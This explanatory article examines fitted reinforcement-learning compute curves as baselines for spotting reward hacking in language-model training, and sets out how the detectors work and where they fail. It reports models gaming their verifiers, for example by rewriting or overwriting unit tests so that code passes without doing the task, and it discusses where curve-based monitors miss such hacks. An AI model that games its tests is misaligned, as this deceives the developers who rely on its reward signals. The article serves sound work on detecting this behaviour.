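# Fitted compute curves as a baseline for detecting reward hacking in reinforcement learning

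## What is a reinforcement learning compute curve, and why compare a run with one?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by grading its actions and updating it to make highly graded actions more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In mathematics and programming, a computer program called a *verifier* can do the grading. Researchers call this variant reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The verifier may check a final number against an answer key, or it may run unit tests, which are short checks that code returns the right output for known inputs.

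A compute curve plots how often the verifier accepts a model's answers against the amount of compute used in training. Since late 2025 researchers have fitted S-shaped formulas to such curves to forecast where a run will level off, largely to choose between training methods. The forecasts may also help detect reward hacking. If a model that is learning the task follows a predictable curve, a model whose run departs from that curve may be learning something else.

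### How a training step works

For example, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. At each step, the model wrote 16 separate answers to each of 48 problems, and each of the 768 answers received a reward.

The algorithm then compares the answers to a problem with one another. Suppose a pass earns 1, a fail earns 0, and 4 of the 16 answers pass. The average reward is 0.25, so a passing answer is 0.75 above average and a failing answer is 0.25 below. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation of the 16 rewards, 0.43, gives about +1.7 and −0.6. The update makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely, and the model then moves on to a new batch. If all 16 answers pass or all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the problem contributes nothing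 to the update.

The reward is the only information about the task that enters this loop, so training reinforces an answer that passes for a bad reason as strongly as one that passes for a good reason.

### Pass rate, true performance and reward hacking

The *pass rate* is the share of sampled answers that the verifier accepts. Khatri and colleagues measured it every 100 steps on 1,000 problems held out from training, again with 16 answers to each. *True performance* is the share of answers that do what the designers of the task wanted. The two agree only as far as the verifier is sound. For example, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a maths checker that looks only at the final number gives the same mark to a valid derivation and to a guess with invented working.

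Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the verifier or the environment, without doing the intended task. For example, a programming exercise might ask for a function that sorts a list, and the grader might run a test file stored in the same folder as the answer. Code that rewrites the test file so that every test succeeds will pass without sorting anything. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* introduced a training environment with a similar loophole, where Qwen3-4B, a small open model, can overwrite its own evaluation tests. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates hacks that exploit a bad scoring rule from hacks that exploit a poorly secured environment, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. Under this division, rewriting the tests exploits the environment, while writing code that only looks up the expected outputs exploits the scoring rule.

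Some theorists use a stricter definition, under which hacking occurs only when optimising the flawed reward lowers the true reward. The wider definition suits a training run better because a model can cheat on some problems while still improving on others.

The pass rate alone can mislead because it can rise while true performance falls. Suppose the verifier's only errors are accepting hacks, and no hacked answer is also correct. The pass rate then equals true performance plus the *hack share*, the fraction of sampled answers that earn reward by hacking. If the pass rate rises from 50% to 60% while the hack share rises from 5% to 30%, true performance falls from 45% to 30%.

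### What the curve plots

The horizontal axis shows *RL compute*, the computing used in the reinforcement learning stage. It is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour. The longest run of Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 GPU-hours over 7,400 steps, or about 13.5 GPU-hours a step. The axis is logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples of compute. The vertical axis shows the pass rate, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off. On a linear axis, the same run looks like a quick rise followed by a long, slow saturation. The Interconnects newsletter post *How to scale RL* (2025) describes this shape and adds that a model often makes about 80% of its gain in the first few steps.

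*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that earlier researchers, working with single agents, had trouble predicting the average score at larger compute because the score did not rise smoothly. They switched to measuring the least compute that reaches a given level of performance. Khatri and colleagues claim predictable curves only for stable recipes. A *recipe* is the full set of choices that define a run: the starting model, the data and their order, the algorithm and its settings.

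### What a departure could and could not show

For the proposal to work, runs without reward hacking must stay close to their predicted curves, and reward hacking must move a run away from its curve. A good curve fit does not imply either condition.

Better curve fitting also cannot remove one limit on detection. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) considers a monitor that sees the prompts, the answers, the verifier's rewards, the model updates and anything it can compute from these. The same training run could occur in a world where every rewarded answer is correct or in one where some rewarded answers are hacks. The verifier and the model together determine everything in the record, so the record is identical in both worlds, and the monitor raises the alarm in both or in neither. Its detection rate with hacks therefore equals its false-alarm rate without them.

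A fitted curve is computed from that record, so it cannot guarantee detection. It can still provide weaker evidence, because it adds an assumption about how honest learning usually goes. A departure from the curve is stronger evidence of hacking the more rarely honest runs produce one. In *Predictable GRPO*, Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026) model the training curve from first principles. They warn that a reward curve alone does not distinguish hacking from several other failures, including the case above in which all the answers to a problem score alike and leave nothing to learn from. Their check for hacking compares progress in training with progress on separate evaluations, which requires a second measurement beside the curve.

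### Two baselines, two kinds of departure

A *departure* is the measured pass rate minus the predicted one, and its meaning depends on where the prediction comes from.

A *within-run baseline* is a curve fitted to the early part of a run and extended over the rest. The model, data and settings are the same for the fitted part and the rest, apart from whatever changes during training. This method misses hacks that begin early. If the model is already rewriting tests in the part of the run used for the fit, the curve describes a hacking run, and a run that keeps hacking will stay on it.

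A *reference-run baseline* is a curve fitted to other runs of the same or a similar recipe. Interconnects describes developers who forecast a big run from the shape of many smaller, stable ones. Such a baseline can expose a hack present from the first steps if someone has checked the reference runs for the same hack. However, separate runs differ even when they use the same recipe. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) measured such differences in *SimHack*, using 325 coding runs with planted loopholes. They recorded the *onset* of hacking, the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks. When they used five runs of a recipe to estimate the median onset in five more runs of the same recipe, the estimate was off by 23.5% on average.

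Their simulator did better, with an error of 11.3%, after learning from ten runs of a smaller model. This is encouraging for the use of reference runs that take less compute. However, the result covers only the timing of two known loopholes in one family of coding problems, and the simulator learned from answers that a detector had already labeled as correct, hacking or other. A baseline for the pass rate would not have these labels.

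A run can depart from its fitted curve in two directions. An *overshoot* is a lasting departure above the *asymptote*, the level at which the fitted curve flattens out. If the forecast asymptote is 60% and the pass rate settles at 70%, the overshoot is 10 percentage points. An overshoot is a reason to suspect reward hacking because a hack can earn passes on problems the model cannot solve, which can lift the pass rate above what the model could reach honestly. However, the asymptote may partly result from the choice of formula. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both an S-curve and a straight line in log compute, and both matched the observed range well, although the straight line never flattens out.

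An *early plateau* is a run that levels off sooner than its baseline predicts. Hacking might cause one if the model settles on a trick that works for only some of the problems and stops acquiring the skill that would solve the rest, though this is a conjecture. A plateau can also result from how performance is measured. On an evaluation without the loophole, a hacking run appears to stall while its training score rises sharply, as *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) shows on two reasoning tasks. Held-out problems scored by the same flawed verifier would not reveal the hacking, because the model can exploit the loophole on them too.

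### Two earlier lines of work

The worry about sudden departures from a trend goes back at least to Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, who trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. As they enlarged the agents' networks, true reward dropped in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it dropped abruptly. In one traffic simulation, small networks learned to merge a car smoothly, while larger ones parked it on the ramp, which raised average speed but left its passengers stuck. Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating visible trends would not catch every case, and they proposed an anomaly detection task called Polynomaly. Their detectors ignored reward and compared the actions of a suspect agent with those of a trusted one, and each performed near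 or below chance on at least one of the five subtasks. Comparing a run with a fitted curve requires no trusted agent, because the signal is reward departing from the extrapolation. This would probably have caught the abrupt shifts, where the flawed reward rose sharply, but it would have missed another of their experiments, in which finer control over the car left the flawed reward roughly constant while true reward fell. Later work has studied both the onset of hacking and its detection in language models. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports a repeatable sequence in coding runs, in which models try to hack and fail, return to honest solving, and then hack successfully. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a language-model agent to look for the onset of hacking in training logs.

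Curve fitting entered the subject with Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They trained against a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and let a larger "gold" model stand in for the truth. Gold reward first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning it followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

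where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's answers have moved from those of the starting model, and α and β are fitted constants. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1); beyond it, further optimisation does harm. Their curve therefore has true reward on its vertical axis and distance from the starting model on its horizontal one, whereas a compute curve has the pass rate and GPU-hours. The closest counterpart to the pass rate in their experiments is the proxy reward, the score that training pushes up, and for that they could find no satisfactory formula: their fits came out too low at larger distances. They also cautioned that the laws might break down once models grow capable enough to manipulate the reward deliberately. Successors have mostly stayed on the side of true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization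 in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula describes methods that train no separate reward model, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data, and found that the gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the permitted divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The S-curves of 2025 took up the side that Gao and colleagues had left without a formula, and they did so with a score that cannot rise above 100%.

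## How is the saturating curve fitted?

The S-curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted predicts the pass rate R after C GPU-hours of reinforcement learning:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R0 is the pass rate at the start, and fitting the curve determines the other three parameters. The asymptote A is the pass rate at which the curve levels off. The midpoint C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, A − R0. The exponent B sets how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues chose this form after finding it more stable than the power laws usually fit to pre-training.

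The fraction 1 / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B) is the share of the total gain that the run has made so far. Early in a run, C is much smaller than C_mid, so (C_mid/C)^B is large, the fraction is close to 0 and the predicted pass rate is close to R0. As C grows, (C_mid/C)^B shrinks towards 0, the fraction approaches 1 and the predicted pass rate approaches A. When C equals C_mid, the fraction is one half for any value of B. The fraction is a logistic function of log compute, so the curve is S-shaped and symmetrical about its midpoint when plotted on a logarithmic compute axis.

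### What each parameter changes

Raising A while holding the other parameters fixed stretches the curve upwards, so the run gains more at every point and levels off higher. Raising C_mid slides the curve to the right without changing its shape. If C_mid doubles, the run needs twice the compute to reach any given pass rate.

Under the formula, a run's compute must grow by a factor of 81^(1/B) to take it from 10% of its gain to 90%. This factor is 81 when B = 1 and 9 when B = 2. A larger B also lowers the curve before the midpoint and raises it afterwards, so a steep run can look worse than a shallow one at first.

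For their standard long run on the 8-billion-parameter model, Khatri and colleagues report A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours. They do not say how they set R0, so the following example assumes that R0 = 0.25. The total gain is then 0.36. At 2,542 GPU-hours the run has made half of it, which puts the pass rate at 0.25 + 0.18 = 0.43. At 8,000 GPU-hours the calculation has four steps:

1. C_mid/C = 2,542/8,000 = 0.318.
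2. Raising this to the power 1.92 gives 0.111.
3. The share of the gain is 1/1.111 = 0.900.
4. The pass rate is 0.25 + 0.900 × 0.36 = 0.574.

The same steps give a pass rate of 0.600 at 16,000 GPU-hours. The second 8,000 GPU-hours therefore add only 2.6 percentage points, and all further training could add just one more. A lasting rise of five points after 16,000 GPU-hours would overshoot this curve, but the same rise around the midpoint is ordinary progress. The pass rate there climbs by about 12 points for each doubling of compute.

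The assumed R0 mainly affects the early part of the curve. If R0 were 0.35, the prediction would rise from 0.43 to 0.48 at the midpoint, but only from 0.600 to 0.603 at 16,000 GPU-hours.

### What the study used the curves for

Khatri and colleagues released the paper in October 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of the experiments trained the 8-billion-parameter model, and some trained Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its blocks of parameters for each piece of text. A typical run used 80 GPUs, 64 to generate answers and 16 to update the model, so a run of 16,000 GPU-hours would take 200 hours, or a little over eight days.

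*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* used fitted curves to find which design choices work best at scale. Running every candidate recipe to its limit would take too much compute, and comparing short runs can favor the wrong recipe. The study therefore began with runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, each changing one part of the recipe, and compared the fitted parameters. For example, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the fitted asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61. The study combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then tested it by undoing one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of these variants had similar asymptotes and differed mainly in how quickly they approached them.

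The table gives the published parameters for several of the large runs, all variations on ScaleRL. The last column is calculated from those parameters and does not depend on R0.

| Run | A | B | C_mid (GPU-hours) | Compute for 90% of the gain (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 | about 8,000 |
| Longer answers allowed (32,000 tokens) | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 | about 36,000 |
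| Larger batch (2,048 instead of 768) | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 | about 40,000 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 | about 16,000 |
| Maths and code together, maths score | 0.595 | 2.05 | 2,896 | about 8,500 |
| Maths and code together, code score | 0.615 | 1.09 | 1,675 | about 12,600 |

Allowing longer answers gives a higher asymptote, but someone who compared the two settings at 16,000 GPU-hours would have chosen the standard one. This illustrates why Khatri and colleagues cared so much about the asymptote. With R0 again assumed to be 0.25, the fitted curve for long answers reaches only 0.51 at that point, nine points behind the standard run, and catches up at around 37,000 GPU-hours.

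In the last two rows, the code score has a lower C_mid than the maths score but also a much smaller exponent B. It therefore reaches half of its gain earlier but takes longer to reach 90%, and it is still climbing when the maths score has almost stopped. This slow approach to the ceiling makes an overshoot harder to spot in coding, where unit tests give a model the opportunity to cheat.

To compare efficiency between recipes with similar asymptotes, Khatri and colleagues rearranged the formula. An equivalent version is

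(R − R0) / (A − R) = (C/C_mid)^B

Plotting the logarithm of the left-hand side against the logarithm of C gives a straight line with slope B. They averaged A over the runs, refitted each run with that shared value and compared the slopes. When the pass rate exceeds A, the left-hand side is negative and has no logarithm, so the plot cannot show an overshoot.

Their main goal was to identify recipes that scale reliably, and they say that predicting the performance of one fixed recipe was not the main purpose. They think highly robust fits would typically need hundreds or thousands of measurements per run, which they could not afford. They did not propose the curve as a test for reward hacking. That use is more demanding because it depends on the difference between one run and its own prediction. An error that affects every recipe equally changes that difference but does little harm to a ranking.

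### Why they fitted the held-out pass rate

Khatri and colleagues chose the 1,000 held-out problems at random from Polaris-53K, a collection of roughly 53,000 maths problems, and trained on the rest. Their runs go through the training problems several times, so scores on those problems could rise partly because the model had seen them before.

ScaleRL's data filter is another reason not to fit the curve to the training reward. Once the model passes a problem at least 90% of the time, ScaleRL removes that problem from all later passes through the data, since easy problems use compute without teaching much. This changes the average reward even if the model does not change. Suppose 200 problems have a pass rate of 95% and 800 have a pass rate of 50%, for an average of 59%. After the filter removes the 200 easy problems, the average is 50%, and a curve fitted to the training reward would show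 a nine-point fall even though the model's ability had not changed. The held-out set avoids this because it keeps the same problems throughout.

Some recipes add a penalty for very long answers, so the training reward combines correctness with length. Even without a penalty, the reward is on a different scale from the pass rate. Khatri and colleagues give +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, so an average reward of 0.2 corresponds to a pass rate of 60%.

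The held-out score still comes from a verifier, so a hack that works in training can raise it too. For maths, the software strips out the model's reasoning, then automated checkers such as the symbolic maths library SymPy compare the final answer with the answer key. For code, a custom environment runs unit tests.

### The fitting procedure

Every 100 steps, the model generates 16,000 answers to the held-out problems, and the share that pass becomes one point on the graph. In the standard setup, 1,000 steps take about 1,500 GPU-hours, so the points are about 150 GPU-hours apart.

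Khatri and colleagues normally exclude the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training problems, from the fit. The pass rate rises quickly and almost in a straight line during that period, and follows the S-curve only afterwards. Less stable recipes may also stall or jump temporarily in this phase. The threshold is a rule of thumb. Fits with a smaller cutoff often picked up noise, and a larger cutoff left too few points. The 1,500-hour cutoff leaves roughly 13 to 17 points for a run of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and about 43 for a fit that stops at 8,000.

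The cutoff matters less for the longest run. Each step uses so much more compute that 1,500 GPU-hours covers little more than 100 steps, so the cutoff removes only the first point or so. The fitted asymptote stayed at 0.645 when that early stretch was included. In a smaller run, the cutoff discards many more points, including any that show hacking. A jump caused by an easily learned hack could look like the fast initial rise that the procedure is meant to skip.

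Khatri and colleagues found it difficult to fit A, B and C_mid all at once, probably because a higher asymptote with a later midpoint can produce nearly the same curve over a short range. For example, a curve with A = 0.700, B = 1.59, C_mid = 3,404 and the same assumed R0 differs from the worked curve above (A = 0.610) by less than 0.7 percentage points between 1,500 and 4,000 GPU-hours. By 16,000 GPU-hours, the two are 6.5 points apart.

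They therefore used a grid search over 71 values of A, from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005, and 100 evenly spaced values of C_mid between 100 and 40,000 GPU-hours. For each of the 7,100 pairs, a standard curve-fitting routine found the best B. The published midpoints are not on this grid (the nearest value to 2,542 is about 2,518), so the range or spacing must have differed for at least some of the fits.

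The procedure chooses the candidate curve with the smallest sum of squared gaps between the measured and predicted pass rates. Because the gaps are squared, one gap of four points counts as much as 16 gaps of one point. A short-lived jump can therefore pull the whole curve towards it if it falls within the *fitting window*, the range of compute whose measurements are used in the fit.

The grid caps the asymptote at 0.80. This did not affect the large runs in the table, whose asymptotes all lie between 0.595 and 0.710, but it would matter for a detector. If a model would reach 90% without hacking, the forecast could not exceed 80%, and the later part of the run would look like an overshoot. If hacking had pushed a reference run to 95%, the fit would report at most 80% and hide how unusual that run was. Anyone who reuses the procedure for monitoring should widen the grid and treat an asymptote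 at its edge as a failed fit.

### How other groups have changed the fit

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* fits the same formula but measures R0 directly, as the model's score before reinforcement learning, and lets A take any value from 0 to 1. In two of its ten fits against GPU-hours, the asymptote was exactly 1.000. One of these was for a model trained only on maths and tested on the programming problems in LiveCodeBench. The model scored about 35% at the end of the fitting window, and the fitted midpoint lay beyond a million GPU-hours. The 100% asymptote in this case means only that the measurements contained no usable information about where the run would level off.

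The unit on the horizontal axis can also change the fitted asymptote. The same researchers fitted their scores once against GPU-hours and once against training steps, which are not proportional because each step takes longer as the model's answers grow. For a model trained on maths and code, the asymptote on LiveCodeBench was 0.485 with GPU-hours and 0.380 with steps. If that model's score eventually settled at 0.43, it would count as an early plateau under the GPU-hours fit and an overshoot under the steps fit. The other asymptotes moved much less, most by less than three points, but a monitoring rule would need to choose the unit in advance.

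In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. They measured compute in answers generated and fitted the curve to the *cumulative* solve rate, the share of training problems that the model had solved at least once. This suits their aim of solving as many of a fixed set of problems as possible. However, the cumulative rate can never fall, even if the model loses the ability to solve problems it solved earlier, so a collapse in the current pass rate would appear only as a flat stretch. The cumulative rate would also count a problem as permanently solved after a single successful hack, so it is a poor measure of how widespread hacking is at a given time.

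*Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that standard least-squares regression was often inadequate because of noise in training. Its procedure first removes outliers and then uses least trimmed squares, which fits the curve while ignoring the points with the largest errors. For runs too unstable to follow an S-curve, it uses the highest observed score as the ceiling instead.

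Trimming could help or harm a hacking detector, depending on when the hacking starts. If it starts near the end of the fitting window, trimming may discard the few affected points as outliers. The baseline would then reflect honest learning, making the later departure from it easier to see. If hacking starts early, the hacked points are the majority, and trimming may remove the honest ones instead. Nobody appears to have tested either case. A cautious user would record the discarded points, since a cluster of them at the end of the window could be the first visible sign of hacking.

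## How early does the fit predict where a run will end?

A baseline is most useful for detecting reward hacking if it exists before the hacking starts, so it helps to fit the curve and estimate its asymptote early in a run. The published forecasts start much later. In the three for which Khatri and colleagues report the full fitting windows and parameters, the model had already made about 90% of its total gain when the window closed. The forecast covered only the final rise of roughly two to four percentage points.

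### Why early measurements cannot fix the asymptote

Early in a run, C is far below C_mid, so (C_mid/C)^B is much larger than 1. Dropping the 1 from the denominator of the S-curve then barely changes the result, and the formula reduces to

R(C) ≈ R0 + (A − R0) × (C/C_mid)^B

This equals R0 + K × C^B, where K = (A − R0) / C_mid^B. Early measurements can reveal B and K, but not A and C_mid separately, because every pair with the same K gives the same early curve. For example, doubling the total gain, A − R0, and multiplying C_mid by 2^(1/B) leaves K unchanged.

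The table applies this change to the standard run on the 8-billion-parameter model, again assuming R0 = 0.25. Both curves have B = 1.92.

| Compute (GPU-hours) | Pass rate if A = 0.61, C_mid = 2,542 | Pass rate if A = 0.97, C_mid = 3,647 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.265 | 0.266 |
| 1,000 | 0.301 | 0.305 |
| 2,542 | 0.430 | 0.490 |
| 8,000 | 0.574 | 0.840 |

At 1,000 GPU-hours the curves are less than half a point apart, although one levels off at 61% and the other at 97%.

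The asymptote becomes visible only as the curve bends below K × C^B. Under the formula, the percentage by which the gain falls below K × C^B equals the percentage of the total gain already made. The standard run has a total gain of 36 points, so when it has made 10% of that, its gain is 3.6 points, 10% below the 4.0 that K × C^B gives. The only evidence of the asymptote is then a gap of 0.4 points, which ordinary variation between measurements can hide. At the midpoint the gap is 18 points.

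Reaching the midpoint does not settle the matter, because a steep curve with a low ceiling can still resemble a shallow curve with a high one. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, derived the slope of the S-curve at any point:

slope per tenfold increase in compute = B × ln(10) × (R − R0)/(A − R0) × (A − R)

A curve with A = 0.97, B = 1.28 and C_mid of about 6,000 passes through the standard run's midpoint with the same slope as that run's fitted curve. The two curves differ by 1.2 points at half the midpoint's compute and by 3.7 points at twice the midpoint's compute. Distinguishing them requires measurements well to either side of the midpoint, and nobody knows where the midpoint is until the run has passed it.

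### What the checked forecasts covered

Khatri and colleagues tested their forecasts by fitting the curve to the first part of a run, extending it and then continuing the training. For the repeated ScaleRL runs and the variants with one design choice undone, they fitted up to 8,000 GPU-hours and trained to 16,000. They fitted their longest run up to 50,000 GPU-hours and trained to 100,000. For Llama-4 Scout, the larger model, they fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours and forecast to 45,000. The later measurements lay close to the extended curve in each case. Khatri and colleagues plot this agreement but don't report a forecast error in percentage points.

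The published parameters show how much of each run was left to predict. The shares of the gain in this table do not depend on R0, but the last column assumes R0 = 0.25.

| Run | Fit ends (GPU-hours) | Forecast ends (GPU-hours) | Fit end as a multiple of C_mid | Share of gain at fit end | Share of gain at forecast end | Predicted rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 8,000 | 16,000 | 3.1 | 90% | 97% | 2.6 |
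| Larger batch, 8 billion parameters | 50,000 | 100,000 | 4.6 | 93% | 98% | 1.9 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 16,000 | 45,000 | 3.8 | 90% | 98% | 3.7 |

For the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, a guess that the pass rate would stop rising at 50,000 would have been off by about two points, or about three even if the model had started with a pass rate of zero. Khatri and colleagues use 0.02 as the error margin on a fitted asymptote, so this test can hardly distinguish a good formula from a crude guess. The result still matters for an alarm because it shows that a large, stable run can use another 50,000 GPU-hours without collapsing or climbing far past its curve.

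The second half of the run also changed the fit slightly. Fitting up to 50,000 GPU-hours gave A = 0.645 and B = 1.70, while fitting the whole run from zero to 100,000 gave A = 0.655 and B = 1.56. The asymptote rose by one point, and the curve approached it more slowly.

The hardest published forecast may be the one for the run that allowed longer answers, because that run reached its midpoint late. Khatri and colleagues fitted runs in this group on data up to half of the target budget, and their larger runs used between 30,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours. The data for this fit therefore ended between 15,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours, where the fitted curve has made between 63% and 94% of its gain. The forecast correctly placed this run above the one with shorter answers. If the budget was near the bottom of the range, this forecast is better evidence for early prediction than the one for the run to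 100,000 GPU-hours.

These successes also come from recipes that stayed stable. When Khatri and colleagues extended runs of several published recipes, the forecasts held for recipes such as ScaleRL and one from MiniMax. But a recipe modeled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers exceeded the length limit. Someone monitoring a new recipe does not yet know whether it will stay stable.

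A more demanding test, which would need no new training, is to fit only the first 11,000 GPU-hours of the 100,000 GPU-hour run, roughly up to the fitted curve's midpoint, and forecast the rest. The forecast would have to predict a rise of about 19 points instead of two. Khatri and colleagues report only fits that use data up to at least 50,000 GPU-hours for this run.

### How the formula changes the ceiling

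For a pass rate, the power law used in pre-training takes the form

R(C) = A − D/C^B

Here D is a constant, and the pass rate approaches A from below as compute grows. Khatri and colleagues fitted both formulas to the 8-billion-parameter run described above, using only the data up to 50,000 GPU-hours:

| Fitting window (GPU-hours) | Asymptote from the power law | Asymptote from the S-curve |
|---|---|---|
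| 1,500 to 50,000 | 1.00 | 0.645 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.74 | 0.645 |

They judged the power law's predicted asymptote of 1.00 clearly wrong, because the run flattens near 0.65. The power law predicted the right asymptote only when they fitted it to late data, such as the data from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours.

The two formulas agree late in a run. When C is much larger than C_mid, the S-curve is approximately a power law with D = (A − R0) × C_mid^B. For this run, with R0 again set to 0.25, the two differ by about one point at 30,000 GPU-hours and by 0.2 points at 50,000. Before the midpoint, an S-curve plotted against log compute bends upwards, while a power law that rises towards a ceiling always bends downwards. The power law that best fits the early, upward-bending data is therefore nearly a straight line, which implies a ceiling far above the data. This probably explains why including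 the earliest measurements pushed the estimate to 1.00, the highest value that a pass rate can take.

A monitor's report would depend on the formula it used. If this run had settled at 0.70, a monitor using the S-curve would report an overshoot of more than five points, while one using the power law fitted from 5,000 GPU-hours would report a run four points short of its ceiling. With a ceiling of 1.00, no overshoot would be possible.

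The same problem appears outside reinforcement learning. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*, trained models on logic problems of increasing depth and measured how many steps ahead they could search without writing anything down. They fitted both a power law and a saturating exponential to the results. The saturating exponential has a ceiling by construction, which they estimated at 82 steps for a model with 1.4 billion parameters. In one comparison, that model had reached 63 steps.

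### Formulas with no ceiling

Other groups use a formula that never flattens. The *log-linear* law adds a fixed amount to the score for every doubling of compute:

R(C) = R0 + B_lin × log(C/C_ref)

B_lin sets the slope, and C_ref is the compute at which the line equals R0. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Meta's April 2026 post introducing its Muse Spark model reported that training scores rose log-linearly with the number of reinforcement learning steps. Hacking can raise these scores directly. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026) used the same log-linear form in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, which studies model size, data and compute together in mathematical reasoning. Like Khatri and colleagues, they checked their extrapolations on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems.

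*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* compared the two laws on the same two training runs of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters. One run used 48,000 maths problems, and the other used the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. The paper fitted both laws through step 200, continued each run to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, and tested the forecasts on maths, programming and planning benchmarks.

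The study reports an average R² above 0.99 for both laws within the fitting window. R² is the share of the variation in the scores that a fitted curve reproduces, so 1 is a perfect match. The reported average probably refers to fits of the mean score across benchmarks, because the fits to separate benchmarks against GPU-hours range from 0.86 to 0.99 for the S-curve and from 0.85 to 0.98 for the line. The S-curve had the higher R² in seven of those ten comparisons, but it also has an extra parameter to adjust.

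After step 200, the maths-only run followed the log-linear forecast more closely than the S-curve. The run trained on maths and code levelled off, so the log-linear forecast was too high, and the S-curve tracked the run better on three sets of benchmarks and on the average score.

The published parameters show that two nearly identical fits can diverge. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, the fits by training step for the maths-and-code run give 0.447 from the S-curve and 0.473 from the line at step 200. At step 350 they give 0.455 and 0.549. A score of 0.50 at step 350 would be 4.5 points above the S-curve and 4.9 points below the line. In these two runs, a monitor that used only one of the formulas would have seen one run drift away from its forecast, whichever formula it used.

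Forecasts for maths benchmarks were reliable up to about twice the fitted compute, but forecasts for programming and planning were much less reliable. Averages over several benchmarks were steadier than results on single benchmarks. This favours fitting the curve to a broad held-out set of the same kind of problems as the training data. The weaker forecasts for programming make an overshoot even harder to spot there.

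### Why both formulas can fit the same run

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* also offers a theory of why these shapes appear. In this theory, the language model first picks a reasoning strategy, such as algebra or a search through all the cases, from a fixed library, and then uses it to write an answer. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to pick a *valid* strategy, meaning one that can lead to a correct answer to the problem.

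The researchers found some support for this picture by comparing answers from before and after training. On 240 questions, with 16 answers per model for each, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the 16 earlier answers to the same question. Training may have created those strategies or made rare ones common enough to appear in a small sample.

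Deriving the curves requires strong assumptions:

- Training uses a single problem and proceeds in infinitely small steps.
- After some starting time, the language model no longer improves at carrying out a valid strategy, so only its choice of strategy changes.
- All valid strategies are equally likely, and so are all invalid ones.
- Elapsed training time stands in for compute, counted from that starting time.
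- The benchmark problems resemble the training problem enough for training to help on them.

One number, p, then describes the progress of training: the probability of picking a valid strategy. When the penalty for moving away from the starting model is very small, p grows at the rate

dp/dC = k × [p(1 − p)]²

where k is a constant. Growth is slow when p is near 0, because training rarely samples a valid strategy that it can reward. It is slow again when p is near 1, because few failures remain to compare with the successes. The result is an S shape.

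Neither law solves this equation exactly. The theorems show that, over a stretch of training in which p rises from a to b, both laws can match the benchmark score with an error of order (b − a)². Halving the stretch therefore cuts the error bound by roughly a factor of four. This result is weaker than it may seem, because almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. The main text puts the bounds below 1% for stretches of up to 30 points, but the appendix gives 4.9% for the S-curve and 1.75% for the line over the 30-point stretch from p = 0.65 to p = 0.95.

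The fitted upper level also need not equal the score the run would eventually reach, as the appendix notes. For example, if p starts at 0.1, the equation gives a run with a true ceiling of 1, but an S-curve with a lower level of 0, A = 0.97 and B = 3.6 matches it to within one point from p = 0.5 to p = 0.95. At about three times the compute needed to reach 0.95, p is 0.99, two points above the fitted upper level. This calculation uses an idealized equation, not a real run, but it shows that honest learning can rise above a curve that fitted almost perfectly.

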